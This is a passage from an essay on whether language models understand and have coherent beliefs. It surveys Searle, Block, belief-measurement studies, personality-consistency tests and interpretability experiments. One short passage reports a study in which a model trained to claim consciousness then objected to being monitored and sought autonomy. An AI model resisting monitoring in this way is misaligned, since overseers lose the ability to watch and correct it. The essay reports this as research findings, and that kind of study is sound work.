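The linguist Emily Bender is among the firmest critics. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI intelligent at all?"; Antipov, 2026) summarises Undark magazine's interview with five researchers about machine intelligence. Bender saw no convincing signs of real thinking in current models. In her view, readers supply the meaning. Marcus shares her scepticism but puts more weight on reliability, and argued in November 2026 that current AI still wasn't trustworthy enough for many uses.

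In the same interview, Mitchell doubted that a model that can write instructions could necessarily apply them in an unfamiliar place. ChatGPT can explain how to repair a dishwasher and tell you to press the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one to press. Mitchell thought researchers too readily separate reasoning from action in the physical world.

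In 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer allowed for a third possibility besides human understanding and none at all. They asked whether it still makes sense to call correlations shortcuts if, on an enormous scale, they produce abilities equivalent to human understanding. They suggested that AI may have created "new modes of understanding" that suit different problems from ours. Language models would do better on problems that depend on huge quantities of recorded knowledge, and people on problems with little data but a clear chain of causes. On this view, a model's strange pattern of errors shows that it understands differently from us, but doesn't settle how well it understands.

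The idea that there are different modes of understanding is attractive, but it needs some limit. If any pattern of successes and failures counts as a mode of understanding, we can't predict anything about what a model will do from the claim that it understands. Mitchell and Krakauer ask for new methods that would reveal the mechanisms of each kind of understanding, and the idea can't explain much until those methods exist.

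Others say that models do understand. In *Does AI understand the world*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed in conversation that language models understand the world. Masley argues for the same conclusion without claiming that models are conscious. He argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on conscious experience, and that current models can reproduce the features on which they do depend. People once used "lift" only for humans and animals, but now readily say that a forklift lifts. Masley thinks we should decide whether to apply "understand" to models in the same way, by asking which abilities the word would lead people to expect.

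By that standard, errors matter to Masley's case too. Saying that a model "understands timetables" is misleading if it leads a traveller to expect the right ferry every time and the model gets it right in 73 per cent of sessions. Ng and Masley could reply that we need to learn how much to expect from models, as we do with people.

### When flawless answers wouldn't be enough

Some critics would not change their minds even if all the errors disappeared. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story didn't say so.

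In the Chinese room, Searle imagines doing a program's work by hand. He has three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is background knowledge about restaurants, another is a story and the third is questions, or that the symbols he sends out are answers. In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding, since he has everything the program has.

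Searle's argument assumes that the answers are perfect, so errors have no role in it. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he thinks that the computer's understanding is "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. As Ng puts it, no single neuron in his brain understands machine learning, but he hopes that all of them together do. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also rejects the suggestion that a separate Chinese-speaking subsystem in his head would understand it,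 because the subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

That last step seems hasty. To answer any question about any story, the rules would have to track who ordered what, who was angry and who paid, so the system would contain much more than a list of which squiggle follows which. Searle would say that tracking symbols isn't the same as knowing about hamburgers, while his critics would say that at some point it is. Testing the answers can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same answers.

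Bender and Koller's argument also concerns what a system can learn, not how many mistakes it makes. As Durt and colleagues explain, Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker is trying to communicate by it. Because this relation involves something outside language, they argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn it. The octopus in their thought experiment is exposed when it can't advise on how to fight off a bear, but this failure only illustrates the argument. If the islanders had often discussed bears, the octopus might have given excellent advice while still having only the form of their messages.

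Models that also learn from images or from their own actions weaken this argument, but not Searle's. In his view, pictures and the results of actions would only be more symbols for the program to process.

Durt and colleagues gave a third argument for a sceptical conclusion, though they didn't claim that computers could never understand. They expected failures to become difficult and often impossible to detect, but thought that the patterns in human language explained good answers better than understanding did. A model can rearrange these patterns into new text, much as one makes a collage. When they gave GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, it wrote that it had felt more anxious and had intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer could easily pass for a real participant's, although nobody had had the experience it described.

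A critic who holds one of these views can still collect examples of errors, because they may persuade people who trust fluent text too readily. But the errors aren't the critic's reason for denying understanding. We can find out whether a critic holds such a view by asking if a model that never contradicted itself would understand. If the critic says no, discussing consistency rates won't settle the disagreement.

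### The Riemann proof

The explanation from patterns works well for pandemic anxiety, which many people described in similar words. It is less convincing for a proof that nobody had written. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

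If "models only imitate" means that they only reproduce what people have already written, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes it, because there was no earlier proof to reproduce. The proof also shows that AI can discover something new. Masley had noted two months earlier that people who deny that AI can really think usually infer that it never will. Claude probably recombined methods it had learned from existing mathematics, but mathematicians do this too, so it doesn't show that Claude lacks something they have.

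Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work over several months, and Marcus thinks current AI couldn't have succeeded without that guidance. The work also relied on Lean and its library, mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people built up over years. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to much outside chess.

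The proof is therefore evidence about Alpöge and Claude together. Alpöge gives Claude a large share of the credit, at least for the later stages. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's doubts about other fields are also compatible with Claude understanding mathematics, since a person can understand mathematics without understanding anything else.

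Lean's role matters more for the argument about consistency. Suppose a model writes a proof of ten million lines and gets 99.99 per cent of them right. About 1,000 lines will be wrong, and any one of them could invalidate the proof. Lean rejects such lines, so the model can try again until they pass. The finished proof contains no errors, but we can't tell from it how many the model made while writing it. Such a proof is like success in at least one of many attempts, which is evidence of ability but not of consistency. A model that proves a great theorem with Lean's help might still misread a ferry timetable when nothing checks its answer.

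A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it, because a computer can check a formal proof mechanically. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, write that for most of history, people who wanted to prove a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Landymore reports that mathematicians were struggling to follow the Riemann proof. Alpöge released no paper to explain it, and said it would take 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. Some of the difficulty may be temporary. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines of Lean, appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed his computer checks.

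De Toffoli and Duede are mainly concerned with whether people understand the proof, which is a separate question from whether Claude does. Claude might understand ideas well that it hasn't explained to anyone, or it might have found the steps through a long search and be no better able to explain them than the mathematicians struggling to read them. Searle's position is unaffected in either case, since he could in principle have run the same program by hand, produced the same Lean file and understood none of it.

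Anyone who regards understanding as an ability can investigate it with an old method, the oral examination. Rapaport notes that Turing compared his imitation game to such an examination, which can show whether a candidate really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". An examiner could ask Claude why the proof needs a particular step, what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped, and whether the same method would work on a related problem. Claude couldn't use Lean to correct those answers before giving them.

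## Do answers from separate sessions express one set of beliefs?

Treating contradictions between sessions as a sign of poor understanding assumes that the sessions express one set of beliefs. If a clerk at the harbour gives a traveller opposite answers about the last ferry, the traveller has reason to doubt that the clerk has a settled view of the timetable. If two clerks give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has been inconsistent. Two sessions share only the model's parameters, not a memory, so they might be more like two clerks who had the same training. Deciding which comparison fits requires knowing whether a model has beliefs at all and, if so, what exactly has them.

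### Belief as a way of predicting behaviour

Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it, is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. For example, if we say that a traveller believes the last boat leaves at 17:30, we can predict that the traveller won't hurry at 17:00 and will be surprised to find the quay empty. If predictions like these keep coming true, then on this view the traveller has the belief. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures can have beliefs in this sense, and that having them doesn't require consciousness.

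Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman add that the hypothesis must treat the system as rational. Inconsistency therefore matters, because a belief helps us predict what someone will do only if they apply it in a fairly orderly way. If a model answered ferry questions with no pattern, crediting it with a belief about the timetable would not help us predict its answers.

Other philosophers, called representationalists, also want to know what happens inside the system. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) give the example of a user who mentions a personal detail that the model refers to later. An interpretationist might say that the model formed a belief about the user and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would look for an internal state that carries this information and affects the later reply.

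### How coherent do beliefs have to be?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. We can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which one will earn them a dollar if it happens. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the model's internal activity, which researchers can do in detail. They say that an internal state is more like a belief the better it meets four requirements: it should be accurate on subjects the model ought to know, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its answers.

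Coherent beliefs don't contradict each other. If they come in degrees, they should also obey the rules of probability, and rewording a claim shouldn't change them. A model should be as confident that the cup is to the right of the dog as it is that the dog is to the left of the cup. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent.

They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, most theories of rational belief require it, and the philosopher Donald Davidson thought that isolated "beliefs" that didn't fit together wouldn't be beliefs. Second, a method of measuring beliefs is unreliable if it gives different results for two wordings of one claim. Third, coherence lets us see the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If a model accepted that seven is larger than two but rejected that two is smaller than or equal to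 seven, we couldn't say what it believed.

Coherence isn't enough to show that a model's internal state tracks the truth, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent. A model's beliefs can also appear incoherent because of how they are measured. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, which are small programs trained to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true. On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time. When the set also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes may have picked up something other than the model's beliefs, so their failure doesn't show that the beliefs were incoherent.

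### Do the rules of coherence apply to models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether we should expect coherence from a model at all. They distinguish being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being *arational*, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

In their view, a model that has only learned to predict text is arational. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake. A purely predictive model's internal states are defective only when they lead to bad predictions, whether or not they are false. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, but the model learns from text that is full of them, so a coherent model might predict that text less well.

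This reasoning doesn't apply to most chatbots, because people rate their answers during later training and can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think that such training can give a model's internal states the function of being true, and that the rules of coherence then apply. They acknowledge the objection that raters can reward only what they believe is true. But even a model trained to match its raters' beliefs would have some reason to be coherent about ferry timetables, because raters would rarely accept a contradiction about them.

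Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim *p*:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all the ways the model might agree when asked "Is it the case that p?", such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total probability of all the ways it might disagree. The formula leaves out evasive replies. If a model would agree 60 per cent of the time, disagree 20 per cent and evade 20 per cent, its degree of belief is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

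If this definition is right, a single coherent degree of belief can produce contradictory replies. People who are 75 per cent sure of something will usually say "yes" every time someone asks. But a model with the same degree of belief, sampling at a temperature of 1, will say "no" in about a quarter of the sessions in which it gives a definite answer. The ferry model may therefore have one belief that it expresses in two ways. It would still be at fault, but for unwarranted doubt about the right answer rather than for conflicting beliefs.

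### One hidden number and 16 questions

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three subjects:

- *Medicine*: does a patient from a US health survey have chronic kidney disease?
- *Werewolf*, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf: is a particular player one?
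- *Social science*: did people in an experiment score higher on average under condition A than under condition B?

The model answered 16 questions about each case, and every prompt contained the full details. Three questions asked how likely something was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

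Twelve of these decisions came with a rule, which Smolin and Wilder expressed in three ways at four levels of strictness. In one prompt, they told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. In another, they said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above 20 per cent.

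Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case had one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no question *j*, their formula is

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), which turns a probability into a number that can be positive or negative. The value of *z* is the same for all 16 questions about a case, while αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for all cases. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ set the tipping point, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The size of βⱼ determines how sharply its answers change around that point. It is always positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

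In an invented example, the tipping point for screening is 20 per cent. If βⱼ is 3, the model recommends screening 83 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 30 per cent, but only 8 per cent of the time when it is 10 per cent. If βⱼ is 0.5, the figures are 57 and 40 per cent, so knowing the model's belief barely helps to predict its decision.

To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases, then used those estimates on new cases. They inferred *z* from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance. For yes-or-no decisions, concordance equals AUC, which measures how often the prediction was higher for a patient the model recommended screening than for one it didn't. As before, guessing scores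 0.5.

Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the formula also worked well on kinds of decision and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it. The best models could also report their own degree of belief fairly well. The probability they stated as a number had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

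Weaker models were more sensitive to how a decision was presented. They often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder point out that this difference could come from a dislike of risk rather than a mistake, but the strongest models hardly showed it.

These results are good evidence that a capable model's answers to separate prompts have a common basis. Its answers could still conflict, because concordance compares different cases. An elderly patient with diabetes and a healthy young one are easy to tell apart, so a model could rank most patients in the same order every time and still change its answer about the borderline ones. The formula implies that a model at the tipping point will say yes in half its sessions.

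The test was also limited to yes-or-no unknowns in three chosen subjects, with one decision at a time. It didn't include questions like those in CRTBench, whose answers can be deduced from the question. The prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, so the results may not apply to models that answer immediately.

Coherent beliefs can still be false. A player could consistently believe, for example, that the quietest player is always the werewolf. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist would find that hard to do, but a representationalist would want to find the hidden number, or something like it, inside the model before agreeing that the model believes anything.

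### The model, the instance or the persona?

Even if beliefs explain a model's answers, we still need to know what has the beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates, which have different consequences for the two ferry replies:

| Candidate | What it is | Did one believer give both ferry replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network with its parameters, in every session | Yes |
| Hardware | The machines that run the model | Only if the same machines handled both |
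| Instance | The model in one conversation | No |
| Thread | One conversation, even if another model takes over partway | No |
| Persona in one conversation | The stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps one character | No |
| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms at work whenever the model adopts a certain character | Yes, if the character was the same |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", a prefix that leaves open whether the beliefs are real. He favours threads as the things we talk to. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because servers in New York, Texas and California might each handle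 part of one conversation while also handling many other people's. Dawkins seems to have distinguished one Claude from another much as Chalmers would, since he named separate conversations Claudia and Claudius.

Goldstein and Lederman also reject the model as the thing that has the beliefs, on interpretationist grounds. They think we can't predict its behaviour well enough by attributing one set of beliefs and desires to it. We can do better by attributing beliefs and desires to instances, which mostly try to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt gives them.

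Murray Shanahan and others have described a language model as a simulator that can play a huge range of characters. This could mean that nothing in a chatbot is a good candidate for having beliefs, because the model is too unlike an individual and its characters are too short-lived. Shanahan has also suggested that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

Beckmann and Butlin think an instance is more unified than this suggests, because later steps in a conversation use the internal results of earlier steps as well as the text. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If a different model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received the words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with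 "habit". This is why they prefer the instance to the thread. Such a plan can't pass between separate sessions either.

Beckmann and Butlin also take personas more seriously than the simulator view does. Recent studies have found that a few characters, including the helpful assistant, recur in many contexts and correspond to identifiable patterns in a model's internal activity. If the believer is a persona that exists across conversations, the same assistant probably gave both ferry replies and contradicted itself. They don't decide whether the believer is this persona, the instance, or a persona that exists only within one conversation.

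Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much of a belief the sessions of one model share. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, and the researchers continued each piece in five branches, asking for a probability in each. They did this for 30 cases in each subject. About half the variation among the 25 answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed, and the rest was between branches that continued the same reasoning.

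In a related test, answers predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning. But even those that followed different reasoning usually helped predict each other. For an interpretationist, this suggests that some beliefs belong to the model and others to the instance.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment measured a proportion of variation, which doesn't show how much the answers varied, and half of a very small spread would hardly matter. Neither model was among the most capable in the study. People may also reach different conclusions when they think through a hard question on two different days, and we still consider them one person. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to know which session an answer came from, but not that each session is a separate holder of beliefs.

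### Unstable personality scores

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026), a study called PERSIST, seems to show much less unity. More than two dozen models answered standard personality questionnaires by rating statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The researchers put the questions in 250 random orders and set the temperature to zero for most of the tests. Changing the order alone could cause large shifts in the scores. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 for individual questions.

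Tosato and colleagues conclude that models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. That is a lot to infer from questionnaires, particularly for the largest models. A model that answered 4 in nine out of ten runs and 5 in the other would already have a standard deviation of 0.3.

The order of the questions also mattered only when the model's earlier answers stayed in the context, so the shifts show that a model's answers depend on what it has already written. They don't show that it gives different answers to an identical prompt in a new session. Keeping the earlier answers made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters less consistent but the four larger ones more consistent.

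Reasoning usually increased the variation, apparently because the models justified their answers differently from run to run. Reasoning had also made most Qwen 3 models less consistent about obscure facts, and a model can't work out whether it "tends to find fault with others" by reasoning, just as it can't work out a date it never learned. Questionnaires rewritten to suit language models produced about as much variation as the originals.

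Other studies find steadier scores when the context stays the same. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), personality scores varied very little over five trials under neutral conditions, but shifted when the researchers introduced different locations and events. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. Across 50 separate runs, scores typically varied by 2 to 4 per cent for five of the six models. But in a longer conversation, with nine neutral exchanges, scores rose for four of the five models tested. A detailed character can keep a model's answers similar across sessions, though not always throughout one session.

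*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls a trait *stationary* if it stays the same during a conversation and *reflective* if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. In tests of older models, truthfulness was stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. The effect of question order in PERSIST looks like a reflective trait. It counts against attributing one fixed personality to the model, but counts less against the view that each instance or persona can have its own.

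### What a model writes about its own experience

A chatbot may write that it is conscious in one session and that it isn't in another. The two statements conflict if the model is the subject of any experience, but both could be true if each instance of the model is a separate subject, just as one person can be in pain while another isn't. The variation therefore doesn't prove either statement false, but it does make one session's statement poor evidence about the model as a whole.

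Beckmann and Butlin's own experiment gives a further reason for caution. Chalmers has received emails from people who believe they have brought out a conscious being in a chatbot through long conversations, a kind of character he calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had gradually led the model to behave like Aura, then asked it ten times who it was. It described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time.

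They then shifted the stored internal activity from the model's own earlier turns about 15 per cent towards the ordinary assistant, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. The model now called itself a "language model" all ten times. Across 12 other questions about experience, the morality of AI and safety, the average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (Aura).

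The experiment is preliminary, involved only one model, and didn't compare fresh sessions. It can't rule out that the change altered a real experience as well as the model's description of it. The simpler explanation is that the model describes itself the way its active character would. Many users could unintentionally bring out a similar character, so Aura's claims may appear in separate conversations without being independent evidence.

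Agreement between sessions wouldn't make the statements much more trustworthy either. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which researchers trained a model to claim to be conscious, using just 600 short questions and answers. Afterwards, the model also objected to being monitored and expressed a desire for autonomy. Training can presumably make a model deny being conscious, or profess uncertainty, just as consistently. Claude told Dawkins that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. If it gave the same reply in a thousand more sessions, that would mostly show that its training had made the reply likely.

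## What would be better evidence than fluent answers?

A model's prose can be equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, so observers can learn more by changing a question slightly and checking whether the answer changes only when it should. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also look for the mechanism that produced the answer.

### Adding an irrelevant sentence

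Someone who understands the ferry timetable will give the same answer even if the traveller first remarks that the harbour café sells good sandwiches. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, turned this idea into a measure called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who wrote the impossible requests.) C3 compares a model's answers to a question with and without an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle at the weekend.

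GPT-4.1 wrote the extra sentences. Each had to stay on the question's general topic without supporting or contradicting any answer. The researchers then sampled 30 answers without an extra sentence and 30 with one, at a temperature of 1. When answers are either the same or different, as in multiple-choice tests, the score is approximately

C3 = 1 − ½ Σₐ (p(a) − q(a))²

Here p(a) is the share of replies that give answer *a* to the original question, and q(a) is the share that give it after an extra sentence. If the ferry model answers "you will miss it" in 73 per cent of sessions without the remark about sandwiches and 33 per cent with it, C3 is 0.84. C3 is 1 if the shares don't change, and 0 if the model always gives one answer without the remark and always a different one with it.

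Calculating C3 doesn't require knowing the right answers, so Wu and colleagues could test whether steadier answers were more often correct. They separated the questions that a model got right at least half the time from those that it usually got wrong. They then calculated AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier to measure readers' judgement. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group has a higher C3 than one from the second. Guessing would score 0.5. These are averages for 16 models:

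| Test | C3 | Agreement between plain repetitions | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic in words) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

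On SVAMP, C3 ranked a pair of questions the wrong way round about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for plain repetition. On every test, asking the models how confident they were worked little better than guessing. There were exceptions to these averages, such as GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, where plain repetition was a slightly better guide than C3.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The paper also reports results for reworded questions, and on SVAMP the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than the AUROC for plain repetition in all 16 models. Separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern. The C3 scores implied for some weak models on SimpleQA also seem lower than the published formula allows. The general finding is plausible, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the advantage.

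The formula would also give a score close to 1 to a model that tossed a coin for every reply, because its answers would divide about equally with or without an extra sentence. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler version that avoids this problem by counting how often an answer from one set matches an answer from the other. It did nearly as well on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813.

The researchers gave the statistics test to 26 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the GPT-5 family, and the newer models answered more consistently. They call the newer models "more credible", but consistency was a poorer guide to correctness on this test than on any of the others. In one question, the appraised values of a city's houses have a standard deviation of $23,000, and the city raises every value by $5,000. The standard deviation stays the same, because adding the same amount to every value doesn't change their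 spread. A model that always added the $5,000 by mistake would answer $28,000 whatever sentence came first, and its C3 would be perfect.

Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered consistently but wrongly. The 33 models that never told Opper to drive to the car wash were also consistently wrong. A test of consistency therefore also has to check whether the answers are right.

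### A machine that looks up its replies

Even consistent, correct answers don't prove understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and store them all in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It does the same for each later sentence, using only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

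This machine might answer differently in a new session because it chooses at random. Block also describes a version that stores only one reply for each point in a conversation, so it repeats itself exactly. That version could also have a perfect C3, since the programmers would have stored a suitable reply to the question preceded by every possible irrelevant sentence.

Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

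Block uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the possession of thought or reason, but his argument also applies to understanding as a grasp of connections. The programmers connected Saturday with the Saturday departure time, and the machine only retrieves the result.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to give sensible replies.

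However, the size of the table matters when we judge real models. The table lists whole conversations, and a network with a few trillion parameters is far too small to hold it. If the network answers a wide range of new questions correctly, it must be using something more compact.

That still might not be understanding. Block suggests that a smaller table, combined with tricks like those in ELIZA, might do as well as most people in a Turing test. A sceptic could suspect that a language model is a much better machine of this kind. Testing more answers can rule out particular tricks, but there may always be others, so there is good reason to look inside the model.

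### Concepts, facts and principles inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding in a model's inner organisation, and each has at least one experiment behind it.

The best-known example of a concept found inside a model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was hard to find because models seem to store many more features than a layer has neurons, so each neuron contributes to many features. Researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activity in one layer into a much larger set of units and back. A penalty kept most of those units near zero, which encouraged each one to stand for a single thing. They could then look at the texts and images that activated each unit most strongly.

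They needed to check that the feature was about this bridge. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF" as well as to the name. Its strongest responses came only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. Turning it up also changed Claude's replies, as the earlier example showed.

To discuss facts about a changing world, Beckmann and Queloz use the example of Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on written records of Othello games. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which discs are black now. Othello-GPT never saw a board or the rules, but it almost always produced legal moves, even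 when researchers had left a quarter of the possible games out of its training.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from its internal activity. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates

w · x + b

where *x* is the list of numbers that make up the activity, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A positive result means that the feature is present. Linear probes did badly at first, although more complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. A sceptic could reply that a complicated probe might be working out the board for itself. But when other researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", linear probes could read the whole board almost perfectly.

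The researchers also changed the internal record of a disc from one colour to the other. Othello-GPT then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was using the record to choose its moves.

The experiment on principles used an even smaller network, which learned to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the network memorised its practice examples, getting nearly all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get almost every new sum right.

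When researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. To add two numbers it added their angles, using rules from trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scored each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* roughly as follows:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each value of *k* is a circle on which the numbers go round at a different speed. On the slowest circle (*k* = 1), the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, which is too close. On a circle 20 times as fast, 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the right answer, 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. These speeds are only an illustration. The actual network combined five circles, which gave the right answer a clearly higher score than any other.

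The researchers also removed different parts of the network at various points in its training, and found that the circle method had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised material. Scores on the practice examples were nearly perfect both before and after this change. The researchers detected it by testing the network on new examples and explained it by analysing the network's inner workings.

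Larger models provide similar evidence. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active, followed by one for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. If Claude had memorised only the complete question and its answer, this replacement should not have produced the capital of California.

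### Sound mechanisms beside shortcuts

A model that has a good mechanism for a task may also have several worse ones, and they often work at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". Training rewards correct predictions and does little to limit how many ways a model can reach them.

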